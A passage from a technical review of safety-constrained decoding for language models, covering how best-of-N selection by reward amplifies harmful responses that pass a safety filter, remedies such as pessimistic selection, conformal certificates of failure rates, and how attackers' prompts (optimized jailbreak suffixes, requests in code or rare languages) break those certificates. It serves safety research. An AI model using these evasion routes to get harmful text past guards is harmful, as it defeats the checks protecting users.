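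With one draw, 2.3% of the returned responses were harmful, close to the 2.5% contamination among accepted responses. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were harmful, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. A typical set of 8,192 draws contains about 3,200 safe accepted responses and 82 harmful ones. The highest-scoring safe response gets about 1.5 and the highest-scoring harmful one about 2.6, because the harmful responses' scores are noisier and so include more extreme values.

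The team changed one part of the set-up at a time to find the cause:

- Picking a random accepted response kept the harmful share near the contamination at every N, so extra draws alone do no damage.
- With equal noise for both groups, the harmful share under best-of-N fell to zero by N = 32.
- Without any false accepts, the harmful share was zero for every method.
- With the noise for harmful responses at 0.6, the harmful share at N = 8,192 was 70%.

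The simulation confirms the mechanism, but because the team chose the noise levels, it doesn't show whether real reward models have such lopsided errors.

### The effect with real models

Wachi and colleagues collected 714 test prompts from three public sets of harmful requests: JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. For each prompt, they drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and accepted those with a Llama Guard 3 safety score of at least 0.95. They ranked the accepted responses with Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, and used a separate HarmBench classifier to identify which returned responses were harmful. The results are averages over 100 random orderings of the draws.

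With Beaver, the share of harmful responses rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. The team then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same. The share fell to 6.8%.

A harmful response is picked either because no safe response passed the test ("no safe candidate") or because it outscored every safe response that did. At N = 1 there is only one response, so every harmful result is of the first kind. The table splits the results at N = 256 this way and adds a run with another safety test, ShieldGemma. The table's parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

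| Safety test and reward model | Harmful, N = 1 | Harmful, N = 256 | No safe candidate, N = 256 | Outscored the safe ones, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With more draws, at least one safe response almost always passes. By N = 256, most harmful results occur because the reward model ranks a harmful response above the safe ones that passed, and this ranking is the only step that differs between the two reward models. Among the accepted responses, Beaver's scores had a heavier upper tail for harmful responses than for safe ones, and Skywork's showed the reverse. One likely reason for Beaver's result is that the Safe RLHF project trains it on judgments of helpfulness and leaves harm to a separate cost model, so a detailed answer to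 a dangerous question can score well.

The measured amplification is modest. With Beaver, drawing 256 times as many samples raised the harmful share by a factor of about 1.5, but the share stayed far below the near-certainty seen in the toy problem. With ShieldGemma, the rise of 2.7 percentage points is only two to three times the standard error of either figure, and the team treats it as supporting evidence.

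These percentages count only the requests that got an answer. With ShieldGemma, the decoder abstained on 14% of requests at N = 1 and on 1.3% at N = 256. So, by a rough calculation, the share of all requests that got harmful text rose more steeply, from about 10% to 15%.

The label "harmful" means only that the HarmBench classifier flagged the response. If that classifier tends to flag detailed but harmless answers, a reward model that scores detailed answers higher would seem to amplify harm. The classifier may also miss harm that Llama Guard missed. Ratings from GPT-5-mini, which scored responses for both safety and usefulness, give some support to the finding that selection amplifies harm. Its ratings of the Beaver-selected responses fell as N grew, even though Beaver's own scores for them rose.

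All the prompts were adversarial, so the figures say little about ordinary traffic, where contamination should be far lower.

### Staying close to the accepted distribution

Wachi and colleagues adapt their remedy from work on reward hacking by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. That paper bounds how far the true reward of a response selected by best-of-N can fall below that of a good reference answer. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows with the square root of N, because more draws also turn up more responses that the reward model scores too highly. Past some N, drawing more responses can therefore make the selected response worse.

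Their alternative, called pessimistic selection, gives each response the weight

max(0, (r − a) / μ)

The number a makes the average weight one, and μ sets how cautious the rule is. Both papers write μ as β, but a larger value means weaker selection, unlike in the reward tilt. For three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and μ = 1, the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the decoder picks them with probabilities 0%, 33% and 67%. The weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Rejection sampling from this distribution takes a number of draws roughly proportional to R/μ, compared with on the order of exp(βR) for the exponential tilt.

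Huang and colleagues tested the rule on maths and science questions with 8,192 draws per question. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, best-of-N with a small reward model lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With a larger reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Many differences were not statistically significant, and the team used the best μ for their own method but did not tune N for best-of-N.

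Wachi and colleagues apply this rule to the accepted responses only, after limiting the rewards to a fixed range of width R. They prove that

share of harmful responses ≤ κ + √((R/μ) × κ × (1 − κ))

for every N, given that the decoder returns something. With κ = 0.1% and R/μ = 3, this is 5.6%. Their proof also contains a fact that gives a tighter limit: no weight exceeds 1 + R/μ. The harmful share is therefore at most (1 + R/μ) × κ, or 0.4% in this example.

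In the toy problem with μ = 1, the rule kept the harmful share between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N up to 8,192. At N = 8,192, lowering μ to 0.1 raised the share to 4.2%, and lowering μ to 0.02 raised it to 15%. With a small μ, the rule approaches best-of-N and has the same problem.

Pessimistic selection limits amplification, but it doesn't identify which accepted responses are harmful. It also limits how far a good reward model can reduce harm. With Skywork at N = 256, pessimistic selection returned harmful text 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork tended to score the safe responses highest, so picking the top-scoring response reduced harm, while pessimistic selection stayed closer to the 9.1% contamination.

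### Choosing N, β and the reward model

In best-of-N, N controls both the chance of finding an acceptable response and the strength of selection. Soft or pessimistic selection separates the two, so N can be large enough to make abstention rare on ordinary prompts while β or μ limits the amplification.

An operator who wants the harmful share to stay below δ can turn the ceiling around to get the largest safe tilt:

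βR ≤ log( (δ / (1 − δ)) × ((1 − κ) / κ) )

With κ = 0.1% and δ = 1%, βR can be at most 2.3. With κ = 0.5%, it can be at most 0.7. If κ is above δ, no tilt meets the target, and the operator needs a better safety test or more refusals. R must be a real limit on the scores, so unbounded reward scores need clipping first. With plain best-of-N, the corresponding rule is N ≤ δ/κ, which allows at most ten accepted draws in the first example.

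Applying these limits requires κ for the specific prompt. Wachi and colleagues prove that κ is at most e²/(c²q), where e is the root-mean-square error of the safety score on that prompt, c is the score a response needs to pass, and q is the acceptance rate. With e = 0.1 and c = 0.95, the bound is 1.2% when 90% of draws pass and 55% when 2% pass. So when few draws pass, a decoder that doesn't refuse could at least stop selecting by reward.

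Quality also limits how large N and β should be. In Huang and colleagues' bound, the best N for best-of-N is roughly proportional to the reward model's error to the power −2/3, so cutting the error to an eighth raises the best N about fourfold. Since nobody knows that error exactly, the operator has to find the best setting by experiment. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduce a procedure for this, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It takes responses scored by both the reward model and a more trustworthy source, perhaps a slower judge, and solves for the N or β at which the trustworthy score stops improving.

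HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. The theorem's conditions allow any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose a response is good only if it ranks in the bottom half of the reward model's scores or between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. Best-of-N then returns a good response 51% of the time at N = 1, 8% at N = 5, 54% at N = 100 and 0.7% at N = 5,000. An operator should therefore measure the true reward across the whole range of N in use instead of trusting a single solution.

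In the language-model experiment, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of selection rule. To compare reward models, an operator can collect accepted responses to hostile prompts, have a separate judge label them safe or unsafe, and check which group gets the highest scores. Average accuracy is a poor guide because selection at a large N depends on the top scores. An operator can also rank the accepted responses by reward minus a multiple of cost, the score from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Best-of-N on that score alone guarantees only a limit on average cost, but using it after a filter could lower the ranking of unsafe responses that the filter missed and the cost model detects. Wachi and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would help little if the cost model and the filter made the same mistakes.

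Any such comparison covers only the part of the tail that appears in the sample. A thousand labelled responses will usually contain no example of a false accept that occurs once in 10,000 draws, but a decoder that draws 256 responses per request would produce one about once every 40 requests.

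## Certifying a failure rate from data

An operator can calculate an upper limit on a decoder's failure rate by running the decoder on a calibration set, labelling the responses and counting the harmful ones that pass the safety test. The limit applies to later prompts of the same kind, and the number of labelled examples restricts how tight it can be.

### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

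*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing a setting that keeps an average loss below a target. Einbinder and colleagues used it to limit needless interventions, and it can limit harm in the same way.

Suppose a decoder draws one response and returns it only if its safety score is above a threshold t. To keep the rate of harmful responses at or below α, the operator takes three steps:

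1. Draw a response to each of n calibration prompts, record its safety score, and label it harmful or safe.
2. For each possible t, count the harmful responses that score above it. Call this count k.
3. Use the lowest t for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. If there is none, refuse every request.

With 1,999 examples and α = 0.1%, k can be at most 1. The method then sets t to the second-highest score among the harmful responses in the calibration set, so only one of them passes.

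This works because the response to the next request can be treated as one more example, making n + 1. If all the examples come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. So if at most a share α of the n + 1 examples are harmful responses that the threshold lets through, the new one is such a response with probability at most α. The operator doesn't know the new label, so the formula adds 1 to count it as a failure in advance. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets more harm through.

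The proof doesn't require an accurate safety score, but an inaccurate one leads to more refusals. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and the operator has 9,999 examples, about 100 of them harmful. A target failure rate of 0.1% allows nine of the harmful ones to pass. With the invented classifier from earlier, whose scores for safe and harmful text were three standard deviations apart, meeting this target blocks about 5% of safe responses. With random scores, it would block about 91% of them.

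### How many examples a claim needs

If no harmful response passes, the formula reduces to 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α, so certifying an average failure rate of at most 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the random choice of calibration set and the next request. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that fails more often than α.

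An operator may want 95% confidence in the one threshold in use. If a decoder's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent examples is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%, this falls below 5% at n = 2,995. With only 999 examples, a decoder that fails 0.3% of the time would show no failures 5% of the time.

The table gives the number of examples needed when some harmful responses pass. The 95% confidence columns assume that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the data.

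| Harmful responses that pass | Average at most 0.1% | At most 0.1%, 95% confidence | Average at most 0.01% | At most 0.01%, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 2,995 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 1,999 | about 4,740 | 19,999 | about 47,400 |
| 5 | 5,999 | about 10,500 | 59,999 | about 105,000 |

The examples must also be independent. If an operator samples 100 responses to each of 30 prompts, the 3,000 responses cover only 30 independent prompts. Even if every response is safe, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of prompts regularly lead to harm.

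*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that raise an alarm when a safety score drops below a threshold. The main experiments limited false alarms, and both kinds of threshold kept to the limit. On maths problems, the average version caught more failures because its threshold was less cautious. The choice of score mattered more. On conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, monitors using Llama Guard's scores caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. On another dataset, monitors using a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all of them.

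### Harm per request and harm per answer

The threshold above limits the share of all requests that receive harmful text. *CORA* (2026) uses the same kind of loss for agents that operate phone apps, counting an action as a failure only if it is harmful and the agent carries it out. The average of such a loss can be low even when the contamination, the share of answers that are harmful, is high. If a decoder answers 2% of requests and returns harmful text on 0.1% of all requests, 5% of its answers are harmful.

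Conformal risk control can't limit contamination directly, because a stricter threshold can raise it. For example, a threshold might leave 1,000 answers, two of them harmful, and a stricter one might leave 100 answers, one of them harmful. The share of harmful answers then rises from 0.2% to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if stricter settings can increase the loss, the method's average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

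Selection by reward breaks the same condition. Suppose a safe response has a safety score of 0.6 and the highest reward, and a harmful one has a safety score of 0.9 and a lower reward. A best-of-N decoder with a threshold of 0.5 returns the safe response. Raising the threshold to 0.7 excludes that response, so the decoder returns the harmful one.

Several repairs exist:

- The operator can replace each example's loss with its worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee of Angelopoulos and colleagues, but it can be very cautious.
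- *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes correcting the average loss curve instead of each example's curve. This is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set.
- *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from stability, meaning that the chosen setting hardly changes when one example does.
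- The operator can test thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient and stop at the first that fails a 95% test.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the last method to limit the error rate among answers. Only answered prompts count towards the sample size, so a decoder that answers one prompt in ten would need about 30,000 calibration prompts to support an error rate of at most 0.1% among its answers, even if every answer were safe.

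Kotte also gives a minimum refusal rate for decoders that either return a single response or refuse. If the base model fails on a share μ of prompts, and at most a share α of the answers may be failures, the decoder must refuse at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of the prompts, because it has to refuse every failing prompt beyond those allowed among the answers. For μ = 10% and α = 1%, the minimum is 9.1%. Resampling can refuse fewer prompts because it can replace a failing response with a safe one.

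### C-SafeGen's bound for a rollback decoder

*C-SafeGen* puts a statistical bound on the output of a rollback decoder. The decoder treats a stretch of text as a complete claim once it reaches a minimum length and a full stop or line break becomes likely enough. A guard model, a classifier for harmful text, then scores the text so far. The decoder deletes the latest claim and writes it again unless the guard's probability for "safe" exceeds its highest probability for any harmful category by more than a set margin. A larger margin leads to more deletions. If the decoder makes no progress for too long, it adds random changes to the language model's stored activations so that the next attempts differ.

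Without these random changes, the decoder does not always sample exactly from the base model truncated to text that passes the guard, contrary to the paper's theorem. Like any decoder that redraws only the latest stretch, it never reconsiders the text before it. The earlier two-token example meets the theorem's assumptions and is a counterexample. The safety bound doesn't rely on this theorem, because it comes from measuring the decoder's actual output.

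To get the bound, the operator runs the decoder on the calibration prompts and averages the probabilities the guard assigns to the responses being unsafe. Two standard inequalities each turn this average into an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, and the operator uses the lower limit. If the average is 5% over 100 prompts, the limit is about 12% at 95% confidence. If the average is zero, the limit is the same as for a clean sample above, so a limit of 0.1% again needs 2,995 prompts.

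The proof bounds only the average risk over prompts, although the theorem's wording suggests that each response's risk stays below the limit. When there are several decoder settings, the paper divides the allowed 5% chance of error among them. With ten settings, each needs about 5,300 examples without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for a single setting.

The experiments used two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and added suffixes that an attack program had optimized against the model. For Llama-3.1-8B and a 13-billion-parameter model, every tested setting kept the measured risk below the 10% target, which is 100 times looser than 0.1%. The paper doesn't report the number of calibration prompts or the confidence level. The measured risk is the guard's own score, so it leaves out harm that the guard misses.

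The decoder had the lowest risk of the six methods tested. It took about seven seconds per response, or under five when it stored the guard's work on text it had already checked. Drawing ten responses and returning the safest took more than 40 seconds. According to the conference abstract, the method also extends to queries that arrive one after another, but the paper lists online certification as future work.

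### Testing one prompt at a time

All of these guarantees average over prompts. The method in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) instead tests each prompt when it arrives, to keep the failure rate among accepted responses below a limit ε. Mohandas built the method for factual errors and has tested it only on those.

Filtering by confidence doesn't achieve this. Mohandas gives the example of a model that is wrong 10% of the time and reports the same confidence for every answer. Any confidence threshold accepts either all the answers or none, so if it accepts any, 10% of them are wrong. The model would even be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence each time.

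His method draws responses to the prompt one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After each draw, the method computes a range for the true failure rate. With 95% probability, the true rate lies in that range after every draw at once, so the method can stop whenever it likes. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the whole range is at or below ε, the method draws one more response and returns it.
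- If the whole range is above ε, it abstains.
- If the draws run out first, it also abstains.

The guarantee holds separately for each prompt if the draws are independent and the verifier is correct. The returned response is a new draw that the verifier hasn't checked. If the verifier is reliable, it would be safer to return a response that has already passed its check.

In the experiments, ε was 40%, with at most 40 draws from Llama-3.3-70B per question. The method certified every easy question, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no errors in the returned answers. But the reported number of draws doesn't match the published formula. At ε = 40%, the formula requires at least 17 draws to certify a prompt, even if all of them are valid, but the reported average for easy questions is 9.3.

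The method is also impractical for rare harms. At ε = 0.1%, the formula needs about 3.4 million valid draws for a single prompt. A simple test on a fixed number of valid draws would need 2,995, because it exploits the low variance of rare failures.

### Limiting how far a new decoder moves from a safe one

An operator may already have a safe decoder and want to replace it with one that earns more reward. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, show how to use data from the safe decoder to decide how far the new one may go. They combine the two as follows:

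combined probability ∝ min(new probability, b × safe probability)

The cap b limits how much more likely any response can be under the new decoder than under the safe one. A very small b gives the safe decoder, and a very large b gives the new one. To sample from the mixture, the decoder draws from one of the two and accepts or rejects each draw.

To choose b, they label responses from the safe decoder and weight each by how much more or less likely the combined decoder would be to write it. The weighted share of failures, plus an allowance for the next request, estimates the combined decoder's failure rate. They start from a small b and raise it until the estimate would exceed α. Their theorem gives

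average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen b when one calibration example is replaced. This ε is unrelated to the limit in Mohandas's method.

For rare harms, the second term can dominate. If B = 1, α = 0.1% and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 1.1%. Keeping the bound below 0.2% requires an ε of about 0.1% or less.

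The method also has conditions that many constrained decoders don't meet. It requires the probability of a response under both decoders, which is hard to compute for best-of-N with a filter. Each decoder must be able to produce every response the other can, so adding a hard filter to only one violates this condition. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe decoder into the new one, but this would bring back any forbidden text that the safe decoder can produce. The theorem assumes exact weights, but the team approximates them in practice.

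None of the experiments involved harmful text. In one, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed synthetic sequences modelled on biomolecules, and a proposal failed if it broke the sequence rules. More than 80% of proposals eventually failed without the method, but with it the failure rate followed the chosen target. Targets above 60% also slightly improved the best result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

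### How many draws before an unsafe one

Even with a low failure rate per response, a failure can be likely over many responses. If each response fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 responses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

| Failure rate per try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | practically 100% |
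| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A service that wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in a million requests needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million labelled responses with no failures.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's risk by the number of draws until the first unsafe response, and predicts a lower bound on this number from the prompt alone. With a 90% target, for 90% of future prompts the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the bound. If draws are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the largest such bound is 1,054. An operator could limit retries or add stronger checks for prompts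 with a low bound.

Failure rates are hard to certify because most prompts produce no unsafe response within any practical number of draws. Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict how many draws each prompt can take before producing an unsafe response, then correct its predictions on a calibration set. For each prompt, they randomly choose whether to sample as many responses as the prediction requires or none. Prompts that need many draws are less likely to be selected, so the method gives them more weight when they are. The draws for one prompt may depend on each other, as when a user keeps revising a jailbreak, but the prompts must be independent and come from the same source as future ones.

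The experiment used a toxicity classifier to judge about 30 million Llama 3.2 1B responses to 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget. With the roughly 20,000 calibration prompts in this test, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the bounds hold for about 87% of prompts at best, and for fewer when some prompts carry large weights.

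The 90% guarantee also applies only to prompts as a whole. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for prompts chosen by their bounds, such as those that look safest. An operator who lifts the retry limit for those prompts loses the guarantee.

### Labels, and changes to the decoder

Every method described here relies on a judge to identify harmful responses. If the judge misses half of them, a certified rate of 0.1% may mean a true rate of 0.2%. If the judge misses the same harmful responses as the safety test, the measured rate can be zero whatever the true rate is.

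False alarms inflate the measured failure rate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 200 would flag about 15 in a sample of 3,000, so the operator could never certify a 0.1% failure rate. People could review the flagged responses, but checking for missed harm means reading the others too. At one minute per response, reading 30,000 responses takes 500 hours.

A certificate applies to the whole decoder, so the operator has to label the answers users would receive after selection and any fallback. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on N, but computation grows with N. For a best-of-256 decoder, 2,995 labelled answers require about 767,000 draws. A certificate for one value of N doesn't carry over to another, because selecting by reward can amplify harm. It also doesn't carry over to a new base model or reward model.

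Reusing the calibration set is also risky. Suppose an operator tests 14 versions of a decoder, each on a fresh set of 2,995 examples, and each version has a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is about a 51% chance that at least one does. An operator who keeps adjusting the decoder until it shows no failures on one fixed set may do worse, by fitting the decoder to those examples.

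### When users choose prompts to cause failures

A correct certificate for ordinary traffic may not apply to an attacker. In the earlier example, the test passes 5% of harmful text and blocks 2% of safe text. The base model's responses are harmful 1% of the time on an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time on a hostile one. The table gives the share of all requests that receive harmful text.

| Share of prompts that are hostile | Resample until a response passes | Draw once, then refuse |
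|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 31.5% | 4.5% |

If one calibration prompt in a thousand is hostile, both decoders meet a target failure rate of 0.1%. If the share rises to one in a hundred, the resampling decoder's failure rate is almost four times the target.

Kotte measured how badly certificates can fail on new data, using tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text. When he set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another whose base error rate was above the target, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did no better at any of the seven step sizes he tried.

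Separate thresholds can help when the operator knows which groups differ. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a threshold and a failure budget for each type of field in an AI agent's tool calls, and pools high-risk types that it can't certify individually. Each group needs its own sample, so ten groups with a target of 0.1% need at least 9,990 examples in total. An attacker can still write a prompt that resembles those in an easy group or fits no group.

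An operator could instead certify the test's false-accept rate, using only harmful responses for calibration. Schirmer and colleagues cover this case in an appendix. If the test blocks all 59 harmful responses in a calibration set, the operator can say with 95% confidence that it passes at most 5% of such text. For a decoder that draws once and refuses if the response fails, this limit holds whatever share of prompts is hostile. But it covers only harmful text like the 59 examples, so it may not hold if an attacker asks for the answer in a code or a rare language.

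Adding known attacks to the calibration set has the same limitation. *C-SafeGen* used optimized attack suffixes in its tests but acknowledges that new attack strategies may compromise safety. Even a large sample can miss a rare weakness. If one prompt in a million defeats the test, a calibration set of 30,000 prompts has a 97% chance of containing no such prompt, while an attacker needs to find only one.

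Emde and colleagues' bound for VALID holds for any prompt, but only for each off-topic response separately. Mohandas tests the attacker's own prompt, but the attacker can choose one whose harmful answers the verifier accepts.
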